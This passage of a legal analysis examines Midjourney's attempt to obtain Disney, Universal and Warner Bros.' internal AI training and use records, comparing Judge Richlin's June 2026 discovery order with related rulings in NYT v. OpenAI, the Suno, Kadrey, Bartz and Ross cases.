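Much less is public about how Universal and Warner Bros. use AI. Both joined Disney in suing the Chinese AI company MiniMax in September 2025, according to Axios, but that lawsuit does not show what their own staff do. Midjourney's allegations about subscribers with studio email addresses did not cover Warner Bros. Internal records could therefore reveal more about Universal and Warner Bros. than about Disney, which has already described its main AI projects in press releases.

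The known activities are nearly all Disney's, and each would need a further fact before a court could give it much weight:

| Activity | Type | Fact that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Character licence to OpenAI, 2025–26 | Licensing | The price, and whether the contract allowed training |
| ChatGPT for Disney staff, announced 2025 | Using an outside tool | What managers knew about OpenAI's training data |
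| Video generator for advertisers, 2026 | Using or training | Who built it, and from what material |
| AI in pre-production and post-production, 2026 | Using, as far as the statement shows | Which tools, and whether their images reached finished films |
| De-aging of actors, cited in the 2025 complaint | Using or training | Whether the software learned from footage that Disney did not own |
| Sketch-to-image model at Imagineering, 2026 | Training on Disney's own works | What the general model had learned from |
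| Custom models for visual effects, planned in 2026 | Training | Whether any outside material would be added |

### Training on unlicensed works

These announcements and the reporting on them do not show Disney, Universal or Warner Bros. training an image model on third-party works without a licence. Midjourney does not seem to have had public proof either. It would have had good reason to cite any published example when it asked for wider access to the studios' records in mid-2026, but its lawyer Bobby Ghajar put the central point conditionally, according to Gizmodo: "If Plaintiffs are doing the very thing they seek to punish".

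The lack of public proof is only weak evidence that no studio has done this. Companies, Midjourney included, seldom publish lists of what they train on. A studio could also have tested a model privately and abandoned it, leaving no product for an outsider to examine.

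## 2024 to 2026: rulings in other AI copyright cases that shaped the dispute

Midjourney had no public proof that a studio had trained a model on unlicensed images, so it needed the court's help to find out whether any had. OpenAI, Microsoft and the music generator Suno had already sought similar records from copyright owners, and judges in New York and Massachusetts refused most of what they requested. Judges deciding whether AI training is fair use were also paying close attention to the owners' markets. Midjourney and the studios could both find support in these rulings, although no trial judge's decision binds Judge Kronstadt.

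### OpenAI's request to the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In September 2024, OpenAI asked the court to compel the newspaper to produce three kinds of material, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang denies OpenAI's discovery motion* (2024):

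- records of the Times's use of other companies' generative AI tools;
- records of how it created and used its own generative AI products;
- evidence of its position on generative AI, including statements outside the lawsuit and what it knew about other companies training on its articles.

Midjourney's later request to the studios, for documents about their development, use and policies, was very similar.

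Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused OpenAI's request on 22 November 2024 in *New York Times v. Microsoft*. She held that the fair-use factors concern the defendant's use of the copyrighted work, here OpenAI's copying of articles. Whether Times reporters found AI useful had no bearing on that copying. She wrote that the lawsuit was "not a referendum on the benefits of Gen AI" or on the newspaper's business practices.

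SDNY Blog quotes her comparison to a copyright owner suing a video game company. The owner might have to produce documents about its dealings with that company, but the company could not demand the gaming history of the owner's employees, their general statements about video games, or the owner's licences of different content to other game makers.

The comparison works well for an owner that merely uses a product, but less well for one that makes its own video games by copying other people's art, which is closer to what Midjourney suspects the studios of doing. The Times had agreed to produce documents about its use of OpenAI's tools in its reporting, so the refusal mainly affected records about other companies' tools and the newspaper's own projects.

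In early December, Judge Wang denied several related motions for the same reasons. OpenAI and Microsoft had sought information about why the Times's revenue and web traffic had fallen, and its communications about whether a market existed for licensing material for LLM training. She also applied her reasoning to a parallel lawsuit by the Authors Guild and individual writers.

### Judge Stein's review

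OpenAI and Microsoft asked the district judge to overturn these orders, as Midjourney would later do in Los Angeles. District Judge Sidney Stein declined on 30 May 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He reviewed the orders only for clear error or a mistake of law, so his decision establishes that her view was permissible, but another judge could still reasonably disagree.

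OpenAI argued that the Times's AI projects were relevant to the licensing market. It relied on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 appeals court decision that counts lost licence fees as harm when there is a ready way to pay for the use. OpenAI said evidence that the Times had itself trained an LLM on unlicensed data would help show whether such a market existed.

Judge Stein rejected this largely because the Times had never trained an LLM. It had built its tools on other companies' models and paid their fees. The Times was also already producing more direct evidence of the market. It had agreed to hand over licences for the articles in the lawsuit, documents sufficient to show all its attempts to license them for AI, and communications about completed and contemplated deals.

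OpenAI also cited *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about software that Google copied for its Android phones. The Court considered Oracle's failure to enter the smartphone market because that failure suggested that Google's copying had not caused Oracle's losses. Judge Stein answered that such evidence is not always relevant and that the Times, unlike Oracle, had not tried to enter the market in question.

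Both answers depend on facts that may differ for a film studio. If Universal, say, had trained its own image model, Midjourney could repeat OpenAI's argument about the market, and Judge Stein's main reply would not apply. If a studio had planned a service that let fans make pictures of its characters, then abandoned it because the pictures were poor, Midjourney would have a good reason under *Oracle* to ask for the records, because they could show that Midjourney had not caused the studio to lose that business.

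OpenAI's other argument is harder for Midjourney to reuse. OpenAI said the Times's use of AI was relevant to whether OpenAI had reasonably believed its copying was lawful, which can affect damages and other remedies. Judge Stein upheld the finding that the newspaper's internal use of other companies' AI was irrelevant to what OpenAI believed. Midjourney would face the same difficulty with any secret studio project, because it could not have relied on records it had never seen.

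### The ChatExplorer logs

In July 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft also requested every prompt that Times employees had typed into ChatExplorer, an internal tool that gave them access to OpenAI's models, and every response they had received, more than 80,000 entries. The tool had become generally available to employees two weeks before the newspaper sued.

Judge Wang's *Opinion & Order* (2025), also known as *In re OpenAI* and issued on 19 September, denied the request for the ChatExplorer logs. On the purpose of the use, she repeated that the question was what OpenAI had done with the articles, not what the Times later did with OpenAI's product. Nobody disputed that employees used ChatExplorer for tasks that did not reproduce copyrighted articles, so the logs would only add more examples. The Times had also already produced documents about its AI policies, staff training and use of OpenAI's models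 in reporting.

On market harm, she asked whether OpenAI's products gave other people a substitute for Times journalism. The newspaper's own use could not show this, because the Times could not take customers from itself. A benefit to the Times also would not prove a benefit to the public.

OpenAI and Microsoft also wanted the logs for a defence against contributory infringement, which depends on whether a product has substantial lawful uses. Judge Wang reasoned that the Times cannot infringe its own copyrights, so everything its employees did was lawful. This is true of Times articles, but an employee could still use an AI tool to copy someone else's work. Midjourney wants the studios' records mainly because they might show copying from third parties, so this part of her reasoning helps the studios less.

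She would also have refused because of the cost. Lawyers would have to check the 80,000 entries for privileged material. At one minute each, that would take about 1,333 hours, or 11 weeks for two lawyers working 60 hours a week, and cost about $1 million at $750 an hour. A list of the datasets a studio used to train a model would be much cheaper to produce, so this estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a narrow request.

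Judge Richlin cited both of Judge Wang's rulings when he limited Midjourney's request in June 2026, Tushnet recounts.

### The record labels and Suno

In Massachusetts, Universal Music's UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music are suing Suno, whose software generates songs. Suno asked about the labels' actual or potential use of AI. Its argument, more specific than OpenAI's, was that if AI-generated music was reducing the labels' market share, their own AI music might be partly responsible.

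On 6 April 2026, Magistrate Judge Levenson's *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* denied Suno's request for records of copyright owners' own uses of AI. He accepted that the records could conceivably be relevant, but called this speculative and the connection "tangential". He thought the owners' uses of AI were unlikely to raise the same legal questions as Suno's copying. He also objected to the burden of collecting the records and to letting Suno examine the current business of a potential competitor.

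His reasoning leaves more room for exceptions than Judge Wang's. He weighed a small possible benefit against a large burden, so a defendant with specific evidence of a relevant AI project and a narrower request might do better. The concern about competitors could be stronger in the Midjourney case, since a studio developing a public image generator would compete directly with Midjourney. A protective order would reduce that concern, but people at Midjourney or its law firm would still see the material.

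Suno also wanted records of licensing talks that the labels had started after suing but not finished. Judge Levenson refused, noting that the labels had already produced their completed agreements with AI companies. He also refused to give the labels Suno's settlement and licensing agreement with Warner Music. In his view, settlements reveal little about a market, and forcing companies to disclose them could discourage others from settling.

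The labels challenged the last decision. In UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6, 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026), they pointed out that Suno had argued for nearly two years that no viable market existed for licensing recordings as training data. Suno's own licence from Warner would be obvious evidence for testing that argument. Midjourney makes a similar claim about training images, so it has reason to expect close questions about any licences of its own.

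### The evidence judges allowed

AI companies have had more success when they asked about copyright owners' markets. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by book authors, Meta asked the authors to state the facts behind their claims that AI training had harmed sales or a licensing market. They had to identify when any such market arose and which transactions proved it existed. The authors objected that Meta had the burden of proving fair use.

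Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected this objection in *Discovery Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He explained that the burden of proof at trial has no bearing on what a party must disclose beforehand, but he limited the answers to "material facts" instead of every fact. The ruling helps Midjourney, which also has to prove fair use. However, Meta was asking the authors to explain their own claims, while Midjourney wants the studios' internal AI records.

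In October 2025, Judge Levenson partly granted a discovery request from Suno about the labels' plan to rely on licensing agreements. The labels had to list documents they were withholding about their decisions to sue Suno or possibly license it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Levenson grants in part Suno's request for discovery* (2025). Such a list lets the other side challenge claims of privilege, but it does not reveal the documents' contents.

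Music publishers suing Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had to provide sales data. Anthropic had asked for all their financial statements since January 2015, then offered to accept monthly revenue for each song. On 4 December 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen adopted the publishers' counteroffer of quarterly revenue for each publisher and separate figures for each work, divided by type of revenue (*Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing*). These figures would be enough to check for a fall in sales without disclosing all the publishers' accounts.

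Midjourney later drew on reasoning from *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the visual artists' lawsuit in which it is also a defendant. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ordered Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to identify its business customers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen's discovery request* (2026) reprints her explanation that she did not want to restrict the artists' theories too early because fair use in generative AI was "an unsettled area of law". She thought a protective order could address Stability's confidentiality concerns.

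Grant quotes similar language from Midjourney's June 2026 filing, in which the company urged courts not to limit "the parties' ability" to gather evidence. Judge Cisneros had referred to "Plaintiffs' ability". Extending this to defendants is reasonable, because the law is no more settled for them. But the artists had asked about customers for the product they were suing over, whereas a studio's private AI project may have no connection with Midjourney's copying.

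In these orders, judges treated a copyright owner's sales and licensing as ordinary subjects of discovery. None of the orders made an owner reveal how it trained its own AI.

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training LLMs on books was fair use in the cases before them, but they disagreed considerably about market harm.

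In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had copied, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic had used the texts to map statistical relationships between words. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, he called this "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output did not resemble the original books. The pirated copies, by contrast, had replaced books that Anthropic could have bought.

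Judge Alsup's reasoning supports Midjourney's description of training as learning statistical relationships. It offers little protection for pictures that closely resemble Shrek or Elsa, and it suggests that a court may examine how Midjourney obtained its images. He also declined to count the fees authors might have earned by licensing their books for training, because he did not think copyright entitled them to that market. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

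Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June 2025. He agreed that Meta's AI training was transformative but stressed that fair use depends on the facts of each case. He worried that AI could produce so many romance and spy novels that people would have less incentive to write them. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. It comes from the number of competing works, even if none of them copies a particular book.

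Judge Chhabria thought dilution could often defeat a fair-use defence, but Meta won because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of dilution. The studios therefore have reason to collect evidence of competition from Midjourney's pictures and videos, and Midjourney has an equally strong reason to look for other explanations for any loss.

Like Judge Alsup, he refused to count lost training fees as harm. The argument for counting them is circular, because an AI company's failure to pay for training cannot by itself prove that training requires payment. Suppose a publisher offers a $50 licence to quote one sentence of a novel in a review. If the quotation is fair use, a critic who quotes the sentence without paying has not cost the publisher $50, because no fee was owed.

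Judge Eumi Lee had raised this problem in March 2025, when she refused the music publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against Anthropic. She wrote that they were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had decided whether training was fair use. She also noted that the market for AI training licences had grown during the lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. A court can therefore find that AI companies are buying licences without finding that the law requires them to.

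The law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that July that the question had produced sharp disagreements among federal judges.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first appeals court decision on fair use in AI training went against the AI company. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. To train it, Ross used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court decisions.

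Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in federal district court in Delaware, ruled against Ross in February 2025, revising his 2023 opinion. He counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data as harm, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria declined to do four months later. He also said it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes. Under his approach, the studios could claim lost training fees even if they had no AI projects.

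The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described the case as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, gave its view of the decision in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The court emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in cases that do almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond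 Westlaw Content Fight*.

Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) identified the main differences between Ross's case and most AI lawsuits. Ross's tool did not generate new content, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two companies competed more directly. The studios are in a stronger position on creativity, but competition is less clear because Midjourney does not sell feature films. The studios would have to show that its pictures and clips replace official images, licensed products or services such as the one Disney planned with OpenAI.

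### The rulings still to come

The Times's lawsuit may produce the next major decision. On 4 September 2026, the newspaper, OpenAI and Microsoft filed arguments for winning without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Times replied that the authors in those cases had not shown AI outputs competed with their books. The Justice Department supported OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training LLMs offsets any competitive harm to publishers. Axios expected Judge Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

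The studios can make the Times's argument about outputs more easily than most plaintiffs, because their complaints show Midjourney's pictures beside their own. They still need evidence that customers treat those pictures as substitutes. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) said in November that US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

### When an owner's AI use is evidence of a market

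Under Judge Wang's approach, courts consider the defendant's copying and not what the copyright owner does with AI. Market harm, however, depends on what the owner sells, could sell or has tried to sell. Courts can usually reconcile the two by ordering owners to produce sales figures and licences while protecting records of their employees' use of AI, but this is harder when an owner trains its own model.

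Suppose a studio needs a million landscape photographs to train software that paints film backgrounds. If it pays a picture agency for them, the contract is evidence of a working market and of a price. If its staff look for a licence, find nothing suitable and download the photographs from the web, their emails are evidence that the market was inadequate. Under Judge Wang's reasoning, these records would be irrelevant because they concern the owner's own use of AI. They would nevertheless help a court judge whether Midjourney could have bought what it needed, though they would reveal little about the price of a licence for a character such as Darth Vader.

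The value of such records also depends on how Judge Kronstadt treats lost fees for licensing works as AI training data. If he follows Judges Alsup and Chhabria, those fees do not count as market harm, and Midjourney can win that point without the studios' files. If he follows Judge Bibas, they do count, and Midjourney has more reason to show that no market for such licenses existed, although Judge Bibas gave no weight to whether the copyright owner had trained its own tools.

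Midjourney can also argue from industry custom, and these rulings largely do not affect that argument. Judges Stein and Levenson did not consider custom, and Midjourney can cite *Wall Data*, a decision from the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Kronstadt. The argument gives Midjourney a reason to ask about a studio's AI training even if lost licence fees turn out not to matter.

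## 15 June 2026: the ruling on the studios' AI records

On 15 June 2026, Judge Richlin ruled on Midjourney's motion to compel and mostly refused to make the studios disclose how they used AI, as judges had done with copyright owners in the New York and Massachusetts lawsuits. But he required the studios to produce some information about how they trained AI models, which those earlier rulings had not required of any owner. He limited this to AI that makes images or video featuring the asserted works for the public. The studios could withhold records of AI meant only for internal use.

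### What Midjourney requested and what the studios offered

Midjourney had filed its motion to compel by late March 2026, nearly six months after its first document requests, according to Graphic Policy's *Midjourney Files a Motion to Compel against Disney and Warner Bros* (2026). The parties had taken another discovery dispute to the judge earlier that month.

In its motion, Midjourney asked for documents about the studios' development and use of generative AI tools for making images and video, and about their policies on those tools. It also asked for every prompt the studios had typed into Midjourney while preparing their complaints. Judge Richlin largely refused this second request on work-product grounds.

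The request about AI tools was very broad. "Development" could include a model a studio planned but never built, "use" could include one employee's experiment with another company's image generator, and "policies" could include any rule about which tools employees may use. The documents would range from business plans and research reports to training datasets and model weights. Gizmodo lists board presentations about generative AI among the material Midjourney was still seeking after the ruling.

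Each kind of document could help Midjourney differently. A business plan might show what market a studio expected for AI images of its characters, and a policy what the studio considered acceptable. A board presentation could prove that senior managers knew about a project. Only the datasets, or a reliable description of them, would show whose pictures a studio had copied.

The studios had already agreed to produce some of these records. According to Tushnet, they offered documents sufficient to show when they had authorised employees or contractors to use generative AI to make images or video that were intended for consumers and featured the asserted works. They also offered documents sufficient to show their business plans, roadmaps, research reports and other studies for AI intended for consumers, and their approvals of such projects.

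The studios objected to producing documents about third-party datasets they had used with any AI tool, and their offer left out internal tools. The remaining dispute was therefore about the records most likely to show whether a studio had trained a model on other people's work without permission.

### Transformativeness

Midjourney argued that its requests were relevant to several parts of the fair-use test, including the purpose of the use. It said that if the studios were building diffusion models with the same technology, training methods and public data, this was "a powerful concession that such models produce something fundamentally new and useful".

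Judge Richlin rejected the argument. He relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher. The Court held that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph, which Goldsmith could also license to magazines. Judge Richlin quoted the Court's statement that "the same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another".

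Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, objected that a studio training such a model would have the same purpose as Midjourney, and only the user would be different. If Universal and Midjourney each downloaded the same photograph of a castle to train a model that draws castles on request, the sentence from *Warhol* would give no reason to treat the two copies differently. A court would have to find a difference elsewhere, perhaps in what each company does with the finished model.

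Judge Richlin also cited Judge Wang's view that the first fair use factor concerns the defendant's use of the copyrighted work, not the owner's later use of the defendant's product. That reasoning applies well to a Disney artist who makes sketches in Midjourney, but less well to Midjourney's main suspicion, because a studio that trains its own model may not be using Midjourney's product.

Even so, the evidence might not have helped Midjourney much. Something can be new and useful without being transformative. A translation of a novel is useful to people who cannot read the original, but the translator normally needs permission. A studio's investment in image generators would show that it expected to benefit from them, but a court would still have to compare the purpose of Midjourney's copying with the purpose of the films and cartoons it copied.

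### Public benefit

Midjourney also said the records were relevant to the public benefits of its technology, which courts may consider under the fourth fair use factor. *Google v. Oracle* posed a difficulty for this argument because the Supreme Court weighed such benefits against Oracle's losses.

Judge Richlin pointed out that the Court had not made this balancing relevant in every case. He added that the Court had examined the consequences of Google's copying, not what Oracle did in its own business. In his view, evidence about public benefits should come from Midjourney, which can show how people use its service without searching the studios' files.

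His description fits the Court's discussion of public benefit but not its discussion of Oracle's losses, which included the company's failure to enter the smartphone market. The June order may allow some similar evidence about the studios, because it covers projects they only contemplated.

### Market harm

Judge Richlin thought the relevant evidence on market harm would include the studios' losses and whether Midjourney's use might "kill demand for the original". Most of the studios' internal uses of AI have little bearing on either. If Warner Bros. uses AI to remove a microphone from a shot, that doesn't change how likely a fan is to accept a Midjourney picture of Batman in place of an official one.

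He nevertheless accepted that some of the requested records could help establish the potential market for the asserted works or their value. If a studio sells AI-made pictures of its characters, or plans to, Midjourney may be taking customers from that business. He therefore ordered the studios to produce documents sufficient to show that they had approved the use of generative AI for consumer images or video featuring the asserted works.

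These documents could help either side. For example, if Disney had planned an app that charged fans $5 a month to make pictures of its characters, and expected two million subscribers, the plan would be evidence of a market worth $120 million a year, which an unlicensed competitor could damage. But if the plan also included research showing that few Midjourney subscribers were interested in Disney's characters, Midjourney could use it to argue that it had done little harm.

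A studio's own AI products might also reduce its sales of posters or other official images. Midjourney could then attribute some of the studio's losses to those products, as Suno tried to do with the record labels' AI music. The documents Judge Richlin ordered the studios to hand over could show whether they had approved any such products.

### Industry custom

Midjourney's argument from industry custom was more successful, although Judge Richlin doubted its legal basis. Midjourney relied on *Wall Data*, in which a sheriff's department had installed a program on more computers than it had licences for. The appeals court rejected the department's fair-use defence, but linked fair use to what a reasonable owner would have accepted under "the custom or public policy at the time".

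Judge Richlin treated this passage as dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the court's decision. Later judges may find dicta persuasive but do not have to follow them. If Richlin is right, Judge Kronstadt can give the passage little weight, even though the appeals court's holdings bind him. Tushnet said this was contrary to how one might have understood the law two decades ago.

Judge Richlin added that courts consistently reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence to copyright infringement. The limit is sensible, but it does not fully answer the argument from *Wall Data*, which is about what owners would accept.

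Suppose film critics have shown ten-second clips in their reviews for decades, and the studios have known and never objected. That history is some evidence that a reasonable studio would consent. Now suppose a hundred websites show whole films without permission, and the studios sue whenever they find one. Even if this practice is just as common, it gives no reason to think owners accept it.

Secret training at a studio would fall somewhere between these examples. It could show that a major copyright owner thought unlicensed training was acceptable when it did the copying itself. It would not show that the photographers and illustrators agreed, since they might never have known. Midjourney would have a stronger argument if several studios had openly trained models on unlicensed pictures and the owners had not objected.

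Judge Richlin accepted that custom may be relevant to fair use in a particular case and that the studios' training records had some relevance, but he limited the request to AI intended for consumers. He wrote that training internal tools "would not provide evidence of industry customs and practices" relevant to Midjourney's defence. Even if it did, he thought the evidence would not justify the burden of producing it.

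The relevance part of this conclusion is hard to defend. The copying happens during training, before anyone uses the finished model. If a studio downloads a million photographs without permission, it makes the same copies whether the tool is for 50 storyboard artists or five million fans. A public tool may hurt the photographers' sales more, which is a reason to treat the two differently when assessing market harm, but it does not explain why only public tools can reveal an industry's training practices.

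One possible justification is that Midjourney sells a public service, so the closest comparison is another public service. A company might also take more risks with an experiment than with a product it intends to sell, so the experiment would be a poor guide to its normal standards. These are reasons to give internal training less weight, but not necessarily to treat it as irrelevant. Mealey's reported that Midjourney argued in its later motion for review that there was no basis for separating public from internal uses.

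### Unclean hands

Judge Richlin treated the "everybody else is doing it" argument as one of unclean hands, a narrower defence. That defence requires serious misconduct that directly relates to the studios' infringement claims and injured Midjourney. He found that the requested records would not establish such misconduct.

Tushnet suggested that Midjourney's injury might be the studios' use of the lawsuit to prevent competition. If a studio were building a public image generator in the same way as Midjourney, it could benefit from shutting down an established rival. But that injury would come from the lawsuit, not from the studio's copying of other people's pictures. Many companies that sue a competitor hope to weaken it, so if this injury were enough, many defendants would meet the requirement.

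The accusation in Midjourney's June filing, as Grant reported, concerned "third-party copyrighted works". Midjourney would be in a better position if a studio had trained a competing model on images from Midjourney's own gallery, in breach of the service's terms, because it could then claim to be a victim of the copying.

The ruling is not entirely clear on the unclean hands defence. Judge Richlin rejected Midjourney's argument, but then listed unclean hands, along with market value and industry custom, among the subjects to which the requested records were potentially relevant. He may have meant that the request was too broad but that a small part of the material could be relevant to the defence. He justified the documents he ordered on the basis of market harm and custom, so Midjourney does not appear to have obtained anything extra through the unclean hands defence.

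### What Judge Richlin granted and refused

Judge Richlin ordered the studios to produce non-privileged documents sufficient to show two things:

- their approval of the use of generative AI to make images or video intended for consumers and featuring the asserted works;
- their "development, training, or contemplated development or training of any generative AI" to make images or video of that kind, including training datasets, data sources or model weights.

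The order on approvals added little, because the studios had already offered, in nearly the same words, to show when they authorised such uses. Midjourney's main gain was the order on training. It required the studios to provide information about datasets, which they had resisted doing, and it covered models they had considered but never built.

Judge Richlin thought the studios' offer of business plans, roadmaps and research reports was sufficient. The ruling left the parties in this position:

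| Records | The studios' position | Judge Richlin's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans, roadmaps, research reports and studies | Agreed to show them for AI intended for consumers | Accepted the offer |
| Approvals to use generative AI | Agreed for consumer images and video featuring the asserted works | Ordered production on similar terms |
| Training datasets, data sources and model weights | Objected to producing documents about third-party datasets | Ordered production only for AI making consumer images or video featuring the asserted works |
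| Development and training of AI for internal use | Left these records out of their offer | Refused the request |
| Prompts typed into Midjourney but not used in the complaints | Refused to produce them | Refused the request because they were work product |

The order also requires only documents "sufficient to show" these facts, so a one-page approval might satisfy it even if managers had spent months arguing about whether they needed permission for the training images. Records of those arguments could be more useful to Midjourney than the approval, especially if someone had warned that unlicensed copying was illegal.

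Judge Richlin refused Midjourney's demand for the studios' internal AI records because they were irrelevant or, at most, too slightly relevant to justify the burden. The second reason makes the refusal harder to overturn, because Judge Kronstadt could find the records relevant and still conclude that the search would be too burdensome. The Daily Journal reported that in August he suggested the studios' own use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets and fair use.

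The objection that producing the records would be too burdensome is stronger for some records than others. To find every use of AI at three large entertainment groups, the studios would have to question many departments and check many documents for privileged material. Listing the data sources for, say, a dozen image models that a studio had trained itself would be much easier. Midjourney's original request covered both, which made it easier for the judge to reject the whole category of internal AI records.

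### How accounts of the ruling differ

Neither side won outright, but several published accounts give a different impression. Grant wrote that the ruling "denied" Midjourney's request for the studios to reveal how they use AI, but did not mention the order to produce training information.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* is more accurate, because Judge Richlin did deny most of what Midjourney requested. But it says too broadly that he found the studios' use or development of AI irrelevant to fair use. He found it irrelevant to transformativeness and public benefit, but accepted that some consumer projects were relevant to market harm and industry custom.

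Other accounts overstated the ruling. Shumaker warned that some headlines had suggested a broad order for Disney and Universal to disclose their internal AI use, and correctly explained that the judge had allowed only limited discovery. Law360 also described the result accurately, as an order to produce "some data".

Part of Shumaker's own summary is doubtful, however. It links the permitted discovery to market harm, technological safeguards and the scope of the relief the studios want. Tushnet, who quotes the ruling at length, reports two reasons for the discovery, market harm and industry custom, and does not include safeguards or the proposed injunction.

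It would have been reasonable to allow discovery about safeguards, because the studios' own public AI products might show which safeguards a court could practically require of Midjourney. Some of the documents the judge ordered the studios to produce could describe such safeguards, even if that was not why he ordered them.

### Consumer and internal AI

The order is easiest to apply to a public app. If Disney had developed an app that lets fans make pictures of Elsa, for example, it would have to produce documents sufficient to show the app's approval, development and training, including its data sources. The order would apply even if Disney had cancelled the app before release, because the judge included contemplated projects.

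Midjourney would not normally receive the training records for a private storyboard tool. Suppose Warner Bros. has trained a model on ten million illustrations from the web, and its artists use the model to plan scenes for a Batman film. Only the film crew sees the drawings, so Midjourney would not receive the records even if Warner Bros. had copied every illustration without permission, which is very close to the conduct Midjourney wants to uncover.

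An internal model is harder to classify if its images reach a finished film. For example, if artists at Universal used a private model to make backgrounds for a new *Shrek* film, consumers would never use the model, but they would see its images in a film that features an asserted work. The classification depends on whether "intended for consumers" describes the AI or its output.

Midjourney has a good argument, based on the order's wording, that "intended for consumers" describes the output. The studios' offer concerned images and video that their employees or contractors had used AI to make. There, the employees are the tool's users, so the consumers must be the people who see the results. Judge Richlin used the same phrase, "images and/or video outputs intended for consumers", when he ordered the training records. On this reading, Universal would have to produce information about the model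 behind the *Shrek* backgrounds.

The studios could reply that the judge also refused to order records about the training of "generative AI tools not intended for consumers". That phrase describes the tool, and Universal's private model was never meant for the public. They could add that a background without Shrek does not feature an asserted work, even if the finished film does. Midjourney's reading fits the operative wording better, but the refusal gives the studios reasonable grounds to disagree.

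The same uncertainty affects some of Disney's known activities. Its agreement with OpenAI involved public AI videos of characters at issue in the lawsuit, so documents showing Disney's approval should fall within the order. Those documents might not show how OpenAI trained Sora, because a party generally has to produce only documents in its possession or control. De-aging an actor for a film again raises the question about output, and whether the software counts as generative AI.

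### The limit to the asserted works

The requirement that the images or video feature the asserted works leaves another gap in what the studios must produce. Suppose a studio used a million illustrations taken from the web to train a public app that draws original cartoon animals. The app would closely resemble Midjourney's service, and its training could be useful evidence of industry custom. But the studio could withhold the dataset because the app does not draw Shrek, Batman or any other character in the lawsuit.

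Judge Richlin appears to have applied this limit to both market harm and custom. It suits market harm, where the court is concerned with the value of the studios' characters, but makes less sense for custom. Whether a company had permission to use its training images does not depend on which characters the finished model can draw.

The offer of business plans may be wider, because Tushnet describes it as covering AI intended for consumers, without repeating the requirement about the asserted works. Midjourney might therefore receive a plan for the cartoon-animal app but not the data behind it. If the plan mentioned unlicensed images, Midjourney would have a much more specific reason to ask for the dataset.

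### Datasets and model weights

The form of the training records is also uncertain. "Documents sufficient to show" a training dataset could mean the complete collection of images or a list of their sources. A list would be cheaper to produce and easier to read, but it might show only that the studio had obtained images from the public web. Midjourney would then be unable to identify the owners or check whether any of them had given permission.

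An expert with the model weights and the necessary software could run the model and test what it produces, but could not read a list of training images directly from the weights. If a prompt returned an almost exact copy of a particular photograph, that would be strong evidence that the photograph was in the training data. Failure to reproduce it would prove little, because a model can learn from an image without being able to recreate it.

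The order mentions datasets, data sources "or" model weights, which leaves the studios some room to argue that one kind of record is enough. A judge might see little need for the weights if a list of sources clearly showed what a studio had copied. But Midjourney could reasonably say that a studio that produced only a vague list had not yet produced documents sufficient to show how it trained the model.

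## June 2026: the dispute over prompts the studios typed into Midjourney

The June order also dealt with the prompts that the studios or their agents typed into Midjourney while preparing their complaints. Midjourney wanted all of these prompts and the resulting images, including any attempts that failed to produce a recognisable character. Judge Richlin refused because he considered the unpublished attempts to be lawyers' private preparation for a lawsuit.

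The studios had offered part of this material. Tushnet quotes their agreement to identify the prompts behind the published images and to produce the "side-by-side outputs contemporaneously generated" from them. That phrase probably means the other pictures Midjourney returned for the same request. If a request for Yoda returned four pictures and only one looked like him, Midjourney would see the other three, but not any earlier requests the lawyers had tried and abandoned.

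### Why the number of attempts could matter

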